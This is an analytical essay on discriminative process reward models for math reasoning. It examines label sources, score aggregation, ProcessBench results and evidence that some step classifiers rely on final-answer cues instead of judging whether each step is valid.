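# Shortcut cues learned by discriminative process reward models

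## What a step classifier is and how it can score the wrong thing

Language models write solutions to mathematics problems in steps, and any step can be wrong. A process reward model is a second model that grades the steps. A discriminative process reward model, or step classifier, gives each step a number and no explanation, and people usually read the number as the probability that the step is correct. Developers use the numbers to pick the best of several finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones, and as a reward when they train the policy, the model that writes the solutions.

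These uses only make sense if the score depends on whether the step is correct. But the classifier learns from examples in which many other features correlate with correctness, such as the step's position, length and wording, and whether the solution is heading for the right answer. A classifier that relies on one of these features can seem accurate on ordinary solutions.

The simpler alternative is an outcome reward model, which gives a whole solution one score according to whether its final answer is correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems and found similar error rates in final answers, 14.8% when an outcome model chose the solution and 14.1% when a step classifier did. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger base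 model, harder problems and far more human labels, and the step classifier did clearly better. On recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of the answers it chose were correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model. They released their labels as a dataset, PRM800K, which later developers still use for training.

### How developers build one

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, describe a typical step classifier. They insert a special marker after every step and run the whole text through a language model. At each marker, they pass the model's internal vector to a small two-layer network, which outputs two scores that sum to one, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". Lightman's team instead kept the ordinary next-word output and trained the model to predict a one-token verdict after each step. Either way, a single pass over the solution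 yields all the scores, so the method takes much less compute than a model that writes a critique before it grades.

Training uses cross-entropy. If a step has label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and the classifier gives it score r, the loss for that step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

and training adjusts the model to make the sum over all labelled steps small. The score that minimises this loss is the average label among all cases that look the same to the classifier. So a perfectly trained step classifier reports the expected value of its label, whatever that label happens to measure.

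### Three solutions to one problem

Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with 20 dollars. How much change does she get? The correct answer is 8 dollars. Here are three solutions, with scores from an ideal step classifier and from a crude model that approves every step before the answer line and then checks the answer.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Ideal step classifier | Answer checker |
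| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | Answer: 8 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14 | 20 − 14 = 8 | Answer: 8 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | Answer: 9 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The two models give the same scores on A and C. They differ only on B, where two mistakes cancel, so a test set must include solutions like B to distinguish them.

The zeros after B's first step follow a convention. Once a step is wrong, it is unclear what "correct" means for steps that build on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore defines correctness for the prefix, meaning the question and all steps up to a given point. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the solution continues. Many datasets instead drop the steps after the first error.

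### Where the labels come from

Developers get step labels from people, repeated sampling, or another language model acting as a judge. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still lists these three sources.

PRM800K is the main human-labelled set, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman's team gave the labellers the correct final answer to help them resolve their own misunderstandings. In the phase that supplied about 95% of the data, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, and the team picked solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored well with its current classifier. Showing the labellers the answer might have let the outcome influence their step labels.

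Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with Monte Carlo labels. To label a step, the method cuts the solution off after that step, has a language model finish it several times, and compares the resulting answers with the known one. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. On 160 hand-checked steps, the hard label was right 86% of the time with four continuations and became less accurate with more.

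In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) produced judge labels by asking a 72-billion-parameter general model to check each paragraph of a solution in turn. Their prompt contains the whole solution, so the judge's input includes the final answer even when it grades the first paragraph.

### Validity and value

These labels measure different things. A step is valid if it follows from the question and the steps before it. The value of a prefix is the probability that a solution continued from there will end in the correct answer. Human labellers mostly judge validity, though Uesato's team also told theirs to mark any step that had to be undone to reach the correct solution, which is closer to value. Monte Carlo labels estimate value, and the estimate depends on which model writes the continuations.

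Solution B shows the difference. Its first step, 4 × 3 = 14, is invalid. Suppose a model continuing from that step corrects the error one time in five, so the step's value is 0.2. With N independent continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.2)ᴺ, which is 59% for four and 83% for eight. The step's hard label will therefore usually be "correct", and more often so as N grows. Wang and colleagues suspected false positives of this kind when their label accuracy fell.

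The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the continuing model solves an olympiad problem one time in fifty and is given eight continuations, a valid first step will get the hard label "incorrect" about 85% of the time.

Uesato's team reports a model solution that reached the right answer through invalid steps. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got 12, which is correct, so the solution gets a positive outcome label.

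Value may still be the right thing to predict for search, since a valid step can fail to lead to a solution. Some developers deliberately tie step scores to the outcome, as *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) does. But a value estimate can mislead people who read it as a judgment of whether the step is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining its score as the probability of eventual success. Gadetsky and colleagues use the same term to mean step correctness, and note that the literature uses both meanings.

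Evidence from easy mathematics also suggests that the distinction matters less than it sounds. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model only on final-answer labels, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) found that a model trained on outcome labels could locate a fair share of wrong steps. But Uesato's team warned against generalising from their result, because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer in their problems. An outcome label is a worse guide to the steps in problems where bad reasoning often leads to a right answer.

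### From step scores to one score

To choose between whole solutions, one has to combine the step scores. The usual aggregation rules are the minimum, the product, the mean and the last step's score. Suppose an imperfect classifier gives the pen solutions these (invented) scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
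| B | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The last-step rule does not distinguish A from B, even though the classifier gave B's first line a low score. The mean dilutes a single bad step, especially in longer solutions. The minimum and the product both depend heavily on the lowest score, wherever it occurs. The product also tends to fall as solutions get longer. Three steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.86, and ten give 0.60.

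Lightman's team multiplied the step scores because the product equals the probability that every step is correct, if the scores are treated as independent. The product did only slightly better than the minimum, 78.2% to 77.6%. With Monte Carlo labels, the product no longer has this meaning, because each score already predicts how the solution will end, and multiplying the scores counts the same prediction repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score makes more sense for classifiers trained on these labels because it covers the whole solution, and it worked better for several of them in their tests.

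The standard use of the combined score is Best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N is also a popular test of the classifier, but it is a flawed one because evaluators normally grade the chosen solution on its final answer alone. Picking B therefore counts as a success, and the answer checker from the pen example would do very well.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. It has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from grade school to olympiad level, and at least three human experts had to agree on each verdict. On the pen problem, the right output is "no error" for A, step 1 for B and step 3 for C, and the answer checker fails on B. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy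 on sound ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. On the hardest subset, one classifier got 95.0% of the sound solutions right but only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source:

| Labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
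| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |

The Best-of-8 differences are small enough that I would not lean on their order. The ProcessBench gap is large, and it favours the smallest dataset. (The comparison between people and the other sources is not clean, because the problems and solutions differ too. Judge and Monte Carlo labels cover the same solutions.)

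Dedicated step classifiers are no longer the obvious choice for finding errors. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a general judging model that is given the prefix and asked whether step k is correct scores on average 5 F1 points higher on ProcessBench than a dedicated process reward model.

### What the classifier cannot see

An ordinary step classifier computes each score from the prefix alone. Even if the input contains the whole solution, the underlying language model processes text from left to right, so nothing after a marker can affect the score at that marker. Li and colleagues point out that this suits the classifier's use during generation, when the later steps do not exist yet.

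It also limits what can go wrong. Solutions A and C have the same first two steps, so the classifier must give those steps the same scores in both. A's correct final answer cannot raise the score of its first step. If someone changes only the final line of a solution, only the final score can change.

So when a solution's score depends on its answer, the dependence has to come in some other way. It may come from the last step's score, which the classifier computes with the answer in its input. It may also come from the aggregation rule. If the lowest score tends to fall on the answer line, as Zhang and colleagues found for several open models, then the minimum is in effect an answer score. Early scores can also predict the outcome without access to it, from features of the prefix that correlate with success, such as how hard the question looks.

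Early prediction is the hardest of these to spot, because each score looks like a judgment of a step. Zhang's results contain hints of it. Their classifier trained with hard Monte Carlo labels accepted 90.2% of sound solutions to grade-school problems but only 41.9% on the hardest subset. The classifier trained with human labels fell less, from 95.3% to 86.1%. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned from Monte Carlo labels that steps in hard problems are usually "incorrect". However, the same base model trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions on the hardest subset, so Monte Carlo labels do not always have this effect.

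The prefix constraint has exceptions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called BiPRM that adds a second, right-to-left pass, so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones. A language model that judges a complete solution is another exception.

### Shortcut cues and how to test for them

A shortcut cue is a feature that correlates with step validity in the training data but does not make a step valid, and that the classifier learns to rely on. On the MATH portion of ProcessBench, flawed solutions average 6.8 steps and sound ones 6.0, so length carries some information about correctness. Length becomes a shortcut cue only if the classifier's score depends on it.

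About 73% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, so a model that approves every step is right about 73% of the time without having learned any mathematics. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that training with cross-entropy on such imbalanced data leads classifiers to reward fluency and local plausibility. I find this mechanism plausible, but label imbalance alone does not show which cue a given model uses. Testing that requires changing the cue and measuring how the score responds.

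There are two basic tests. The first makes a meaning-preserving edit, which leaves the reasoning and the answer as valid as before, and checks that the score stays the same. In solution A, "4 × 3 = 12" could become "Four pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars." The second makes an edit that should lower the score, such as changing the 12 to 14, and checks that the score falls at that step. Both tests are needed because a model that gives every step 0.9 passes the first, and a model that marks down any unfamiliar wording can pass the second.

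The second test is less clear-cut for a classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels. If the model continuing the solution would nearly always repair "4 × 3 = 14", the error barely lowers the prefix's value. A score that barely drops is then an accurate estimate of value but a poor measure of whether the step is correct. The first test has a similar problem, because rewording can change how likely a model is to finish the problem correctly without changing the mathematics.

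## Lowest scores on the last line: the Qwen team's study of open models

A classifier that checked only the final answer would still do well at Best-of-N, so the answer is the obvious first cue to look for. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team looked for this cue in several openly released classifiers. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, scored every step with each classifier, and counted how often the lowest score in a solution fell on its final step, which usually states the answer.

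Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM (Stage1 and Stage2) each gave their lowest score to the last line in more than 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's own two classifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, the share would be about one over the number of steps. The solutions that Zheng and colleagues collected for ProcessBench average 5 to 9 steps, which gives 11% to 20%. This baseline is rough because those solutions come from twelve different models, but 40% is well above it.

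Zhang's team concludes that these classifiers have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome, and attributes the shift to the practice of tuning classifiers for Best-of-N. The count is some evidence for these conclusions but does not establish them.

### Why the lowest score matters so much

The product rule depends on the lowest step score almost as heavily as the minimum rule does. If a six-step solution has five steps scored 0.95 and a last step scored 0.10, the product is 0.077. Raising one of the 0.95 scores to 1 increases the product to 0.081, while raising the last score to 0.50 increases it to 0.39. Among eight candidates, the product rule usually picks the one whose lowest step score is highest. If none of the candidates has a low score, the number of steps starts to matter.

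So if a solution's lowest score falls on the answer line, that line strongly affects whether the solution wins. Zhang and colleagues go further and describe the Best-of-N performance of some classifiers as "predominantly determined by final answer scores". A share somewhat above 40% doesn't establish that, since more than half of the solutions may have their lowest score elsewhere. The count also covers all eight candidates, including those that would have lost anyway. A more direct check would be to drop the last step's score, choose again, and see how often the choice changes.

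### Best-of-8 and ProcessBench disagree

The stronger reason to suspect Best-of-N is that it ranks the label sources in the opposite order from ProcessBench. The team's classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels by one point on Best-of-8 (65.9% to 64.9%) but trailed it by 16 points on ProcessBench (40.1 to 56.5 F1).

The likely reason is that Best-of-8 grades only the final answer. A classifier that rejects a solution for a flawed step can lose credit when the final answer is right, while one trained on Monte Carlo labels has learned to estimate the chance of a right answer.

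However, the Best-of-8 evidence for this reversal is weak. The one-point gap is an average over seven benchmarks, and about 70% of it comes from Minerva Math, where the Monte Carlo classifier got 41.9% and the human-labelled one 37.1%. On OlympiadBench, the human-labelled classifier was slightly ahead. The gap also depends on the product rule, since the human-labelled classifier rises from 64.9% to 65.6% under the minimum rule. Neither classifier beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time without grading any steps.

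The safer conclusion is that Best-of-8 barely distinguishes these classifiers. *PRMBench* (2025), a test that covers several kinds of step error, includes a similar comparison. Seven open classifiers scored between 72.7% and 75.1% on its Best-of-8 test, and their ranking was almost unrelated to their ranking on the step-level test.

The ProcessBench half is much more solid, though the gap depends heavily on difficulty:

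| ProcessBench subset | Monte Carlo labels, F1 | Human labels, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 74.0 | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 47.3 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.4 | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 19.8 | 44.3 |

Reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels score higher than those trained on human labels on grade-school problems, but much lower on olympiad problems. The human labels cover only problems from MATH, so their advantage on the two hardest subsets can't come from training on similar problems.

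Zheng and colleagues had already suggested two causes: labels based on one model's continuations may not carry over to other models' solutions, and on hard problems models often reach the right answer through a wrong step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) later reported the same weakness in a classifier trained on Monte Carlo labels, which averaged 27.7 F1, with 35.2 on GSM8K and 17.9 on OlympiadBench.

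### Last step or product

Scores learned from Monte Carlo labels predict whether the final answer will be correct, so the last score should be the best guide to the whole solution. If the predictions were perfect, it would hardly matter whether a solution was judged by its last score, its minimum score or the product of its scores, because a wrong solution would end on a score of 0, making the minimum and product 0 too. The three rules give different results when the predictions are noisy.

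Suppose one solution reaches the right answer after an unusual opening from which the continuing model rarely finishes correctly, and its steps score 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Another opens conventionally but goes wrong, and its steps score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Ranking the solutions by product (0.043 against 0.063) or by minimum (0.2 against 0.3) selects the wrong one, while ranking them by last step (0.9 against 0.3) selects the right one.

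Relying on the last step's score is risky when a classifier is trained on step validity. Most of the human labelling in PRM800K stopped at the first wrong step, so the classifier has few training examples of steps that follow an error. It may well give a tidy last step a high score even though step two was wrong. The product and the minimum of the step scores still reflect the low score on step two.

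Two earlier studies fit this account. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that last-step scoring did poorly with classifiers trained on PRM800K and much better with those trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024) used soft Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations per step, and found that using the last step's score worked better than taking the minimum or product of all the step scores. A step classifier used this way does the same job as an outcome reward model, but it clearly outperformed one built on the same base model, and the gap grew with the number of samples. The paper suggests that training on every step gives the model better internal representations, even if only the last score is used.

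Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern, and the reverse for human and judge labels, but their full results are less tidy. Here are the averages for the released models and for two that the team trained on public datasets:

| Classifier | Best-of-8, last step | Best-of-8, product | Best-of-8, minimum | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 31.5 |
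| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.0 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 42.1 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 |
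| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 78.3 |

Four of these models use Math-Shepherd's labels or roughly follow its method: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the two RLHFlow models, and the Qwen model trained on the Math-Shepherd data. Of the four, only the Qwen model did better with last-step scoring than with the product, by about a point. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions instead, the Qwen model lost that gain (69.3% with the last step, 69.5% with the product), and RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B did almost three points worse with the last step than with the product. Most of that loss came from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, where it scored 67.1% with the last step and 83.4% with the product. Last-step scoring therefore suits Monte Carlo classifiers in theory and in some experiments, but not reliably.

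It has not become standard practice either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, from June 2026, still multiplies the step scores of its Math-Shepherd-style classifier. *SCAN* (2025), a study on cleaning Monte Carlo labels, takes the minimum step score.

The EurusPRM results fit poorly with the claim about outcomes. Both models are among those whose lowest score often falls on the last line. If their last scores were good checks of the answer, last-step scoring should work well for them, but it is their worst rule by a wide margin, about four points below using the minimum step score. Their scores on the last line are therefore being lowered by something other than reliable detection of wrong answers.

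EurusPRM's training doesn't fit the proposed cause well either. EurusPRM derives its step scores from a model trained on labels for whole solutions, so it was tied to the outcome from the start. The Qwen team compared finished models that differ in many ways. To show that tuning for Best-of-N causes the drift, they would have to measure one classifier before and after that tuning.

### What a low last score can mean

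A low last score may be correct. In solution C of the pen problem, the earlier steps are right but the answer line has 9 instead of 8, so a perfect step classifier gives that line its lowest score. This can't be the usual reason for low last scores, though, because Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors come early, in the first four steps for GSM8K and MATH and in steps two to six for the olympiad subsets.

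A more serious alternative is that the classifier estimates value. A fourth solution, D, helps show why. Its first mistake carries through to the answer: 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 6, then "Answer: 6". The value estimates below are invented and assume that a model continuing from "4 × 3 = 14" recovers one time in five.

| Solution | Perfect step classifier | Perfect value estimator | Answer checker |
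| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (all correct) | 1, 1, 1 | 0.95, 0.98, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B (two errors cancel) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.98, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| C (wrong answer line only) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.98, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| D (first error carries through) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.20, 0.05, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The value estimator and the answer checker both put their lowest score on the last line in C and D, but not in A or B. Counting where the lowest score falls therefore can't tell them apart, even though the bad first line strongly affects the value estimator's scores and has no effect on the answer checker's.

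A perfect value estimator is also a better baseline than chance. It scores the last line 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so, ignoring ties, its lowest score falls on the last line exactly when the answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' Best-of-8 tests, the majority answer was wrong 34% of the time on average, and single solutions are usually wrong more often than the majority. (For a related Qwen model, the majority was wrong 37.5% of the time and a single solution 42.6%.) If a similar share of the counted solutions were wrong, a perfect value estimator would have put its lowest score on the last line in roughly 35% to 40% of them. The four classifiers that exceeded 40% may not be far above that.

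Early value estimates are also noisier. If a prefix has an even chance of success, the fraction of eight continuations that succeed has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Once the prefix contains the answer, the continuations can no longer change it, so the label for the last step is nearly exact. Training on such labels should produce moderate scores in the middle of a solution and extreme ones at the end. Li and colleagues address the uncertainty by having the classifier predict a distribution over success probabilities, which distinguishes a 0.5 backed by strong evidence from a 0.5 that mostly reflects ignorance.

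A classifier may also be better at recognising errors late in a solution. In *PRMBench*, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and another open classifier, ReasonEval-7B, became gradually more accurate as the error moved later, while commercial language models used as judges stayed about equally accurate throughout. In a solution like D, where every prefix from the first line on is wrong, such a classifier would give its lowest score near the end even if its scores were based on validity.

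The table suggests that a first step in separating these explanations is to split the count by whether the answer is right. In a solution like A, a value estimator should give the last line its highest score, and a perfect step classifier should not mark that line down. If a classifier's lowest score still tends to fall there, it is probably responding to some feature of answer lines themselves, perhaps their format.

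The next comparison uses the first line's score in solutions like D. An answer checker leaves that score high, while a value estimator and a step classifier both lower it. B then separates the value estimator from the step classifier, because the value estimator's score recovers by the last line while the step classifier's should stay low. B or D could be produced from A by changing only the 12 to 14 and then adjusting the later lines. The published count cannot be used to make any of these distinctions, because it pools right and wrong solutions and records only the position of the lowest score.

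### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues blame much of the trouble on Monte Carlo labels, and their remedy is to check those labels against a second source. The procedure has five stages:

1. Take about 500,000 problems with known answers and have Qwen mathematics models write six to eight solutions to each.
2. Continue each solution eight times from the end of every step. Label a step wrong only if all eight continuations miss the correct answer, and drop whatever follows a wrong step.
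3. Have a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, review the same solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error.
4. Keep the solution only if the two methods agree on where the error is.
5. Train the classifier on what remains, with cross-entropy at the end of each step.

The lenient threshold in stage 2 accepts a step if even one of eight continuations succeeds, so a bad step gets through when a single continuation happens to recover. When the team tested stricter thresholds, F1 fell from 40.2 to 36.6 when a step needed more than four successes, and to 29.5 when it needed all eight. Best-of-8 accuracy also fell, from 65.5% to 64.4%. A strict threshold marks many valid steps in hard problems as wrong, which apparently hurts performance more than letting some bad steps through.

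Agreement helps because the two methods make different mistakes. Suppose the Monte Carlo labels put the error in the right place 40% of the time and the judge does so 60% of the time, independently, and that each spreads its mistakes evenly over four other places. Both are right 24% of the time, and they agree on the same wrong place 6% of the time. The filter keeps 30% of the solutions, and 80% of those have correct labels, compared with 60% for the judge alone. (These rates are invented, and the real mistakes are surely not independent.)

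In the team's first experiment, the filter kept about 350,000 of 860,000 solutions, and ProcessBench F1 rose from 40.1 to 46.3. But training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 gave 46.5, so at this scale the filter reduced the training data needed but didn't improve on the judge's labels.

The second experiment filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. This time F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5, and Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. With soft labels instead of hard ones, F1 reached only 49.3 after filtering, and Best-of-8 accuracy did not change. The team attributes this to soft labels giving many valid steps a target below 1, which makes valid and invalid steps harder to tell apart.

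The released 7B model reached 73.5 F1, and the 72B model reached 78.3. The biggest gains came on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the unfiltered Monte Carlo classifier found the first error in 13.3% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.9% of sound ones, while the released 7B model found the first error in 55.2% and accepted 83.0%. This is what one would expect if the filter mostly removes valid steps that Monte Carlo labels wrongly mark as errors. When a problem is so hard that all eight continuations fail from a good first step, the judge's verdict will often differ from the resulting label, and the filter will remove the solution.

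The same filter raised the score by 6 points with the smaller dataset and by 26 with the larger one, and this difference is unexplained. More data can't be the whole reason, because classifiers trained on unfiltered data scored the same at both sizes. The rise from 66.5 to 73.5 also has no stated cause, since the described recipe is the same for both scores.

The most useful missing experiment would train a classifier on the judge's labels alone for all 3 million solutions. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from copying a 72-billion-parameter judge. *SCAN* makes this distinction in its comparisons, listing classifiers that also learn from a large critic separately from those that use only Monte Carlo labels. There is some evidence that copying doesn't explain the whole gain, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores only 61.2 on ProcessBench, 12 points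 below the 7B classifier that learned partly from it.

The filter also works poorly on steps whose validity and value differ. If a completion has a one-in-five chance of recovering from the wrong first step of solution B, that step gets the Monte Carlo label "correct" 83% of the time. If the judge then catches the error, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution. If the judge misses it, perhaps because the final answer looks right, the solution stays in the data with the wrong label. So the filter rarely keeps a solution like B with its error correctly marked. Even so, the released models catch more errors in solutions with right answers than the human-labelled classifier does, and the filtering rule alone doesn't explain why.

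The Qwen team also built the test, ProcessBench, and about 69% of its solutions come from Qwen models, as do the solutions in the new training data. Familiarity with their style may help the released classifiers somewhat, but it can't account for most of the gain, because the unfiltered classifiers also learned from Qwen solutions and scored about 40.

The Qwen classifiers and the other four also learned from different solutions, so the low share of lowest scores on the last line doesn't show that filtering fixed the problem. Repeating the count with one base model, before and after filtering, would be a fair test and take few resources.

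### Newer classifiers

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the last-step count on newer classifiers. Developers mostly report scores on ProcessBench, where the Qwen models remain competitive. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents models that write out an analysis before judging each step. The 4B model scores 74.3 and the 14B model 75.8. The 7B Qwen classifier from January 2025 is within about two points of the 14B model, and the 72B Qwen classifier still scores higher than both GPRM models.

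*GPRM* also drops the restriction to the prefix. When its model judges a step, the input includes its verdicts on earlier steps and the full text of later ones. *GPRM* argues that some steps look like mistakes until a later step uses them. The model misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them.

Counting how often the lowest score falls on the last line would reveal much less about a model that reads the whole solution before judging any step. An ordinary step classifier can't use the answer until it reaches the answer line, so low scores there were worth counting. If the model has already read the answer, that could influence its verdict on even the first line, and the lowest score could then fall anywhere. One could test such a model by changing only the answer line and checking whether its verdicts on the earlier steps change.

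## Right answers reached by invalid reasoning

Solutions that reach a right answer through a wrong step, like solution B in the pen example, are the sharpest test of answer dependence.

Right answers reached by invalid reasoning are common on hard problems. ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, has equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among the solutions with right answers, their experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

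*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted solutions from Qwen3-4B-Outcome that had right answers but invalid reasoning into six types. In one type, the "Miracle Step", the model reaches a crucial result or the answer by a route that the annotators could not follow. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a gap between automatic and manual grading persisted as the number of samples grew, though the reward model it names is an outcome model rather than a process reward model.

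### The 521 ProcessBench cases

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each classifier found the first wrong step in these solutions. A classifier trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels found it in 3.8% of them, and one trained from the same model on PRM800K's human labels found it in 38.2%. The team's released classifiers reached 53.9% (7B) and 58.1% (72B), and every other classifier was below 50%. The team concludes that tolerating these solutions inflates Best-of-N scores.

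These averages are unreliable because only seven of the 521 cases come from GSM8K, yet those seven count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. A single GSM8K case moves the average by 3.6 points. Without GSM8K, the 72B classifier's average rises from 58.1% to 67.9%, and Skywork-PRM-7B's falls from 27.8% to 18.0%.

A low score here also doesn't show that the right answer caused the misses, since the classifier may miss most errors whatever the answer is. Zhang and colleagues separately report how often each classifier finds the error across all flawed solutions. Subtracting the right-answer cases leaves 1,500 wrong-answer solutions in the three harder subsets, which makes a direct comparison possible:

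| Classifier | Right answer, published average | Right answer, without GSM8K | Wrong answer, without GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 26.4% | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 13.7% | 16.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 11.4% | 10.4% | 13.7% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 9.7% | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 23.5% | 21.8% | 27.6% |
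| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 3.8% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2% | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 67.9% | 69.5% |

Most of these classifiers perform about the same whether a solution's final answer is right or wrong. Gaps of about three points or less could easily be chance, although all eleven are in the same direction. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B performs very poorly on right-answer solutions, but almost as poorly on wrong-answer ones.

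The gap between 3.8% and 38.2% mostly reflects a difference in general ability to find errors. The Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels approves nearly everything, and it finds only 11.5% of errors even when the answer is wrong. This fits the argument in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that classifiers generally give too much credit to plausible wrong steps. But general leniency doesn't explain why the same model's detection rate more than halves when the answer is right.

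### How a right answer can matter before it appears

ProcessBench counts an error as found if the first step the classifier rejects is the first wrong step. The classifier scores that step from the prefix alone, so the gaps in the table must come mostly from differences between the errors.

Errors in solutions with right answers are probably easier for a model to recover from than errors in solutions with wrong answers. Suppose half of all wrong steps still leave a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, and the other half leave only a 5% chance. Then 92% of the flawed solutions with right answers contain a recoverable error, compared with 30% of those with wrong answers. A classifier that estimates value gives recoverable errors high scores and fatal ones low scores, so it will miss far more errors in the right-answer solutions, even if it was never given an answer.

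Training on Monte Carlo labels teaches a reward model to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step, and that estimate varies with the model that writes the continuations. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) had two models continue the same 1,000 solutions and found that the resulting labels agreed on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions.

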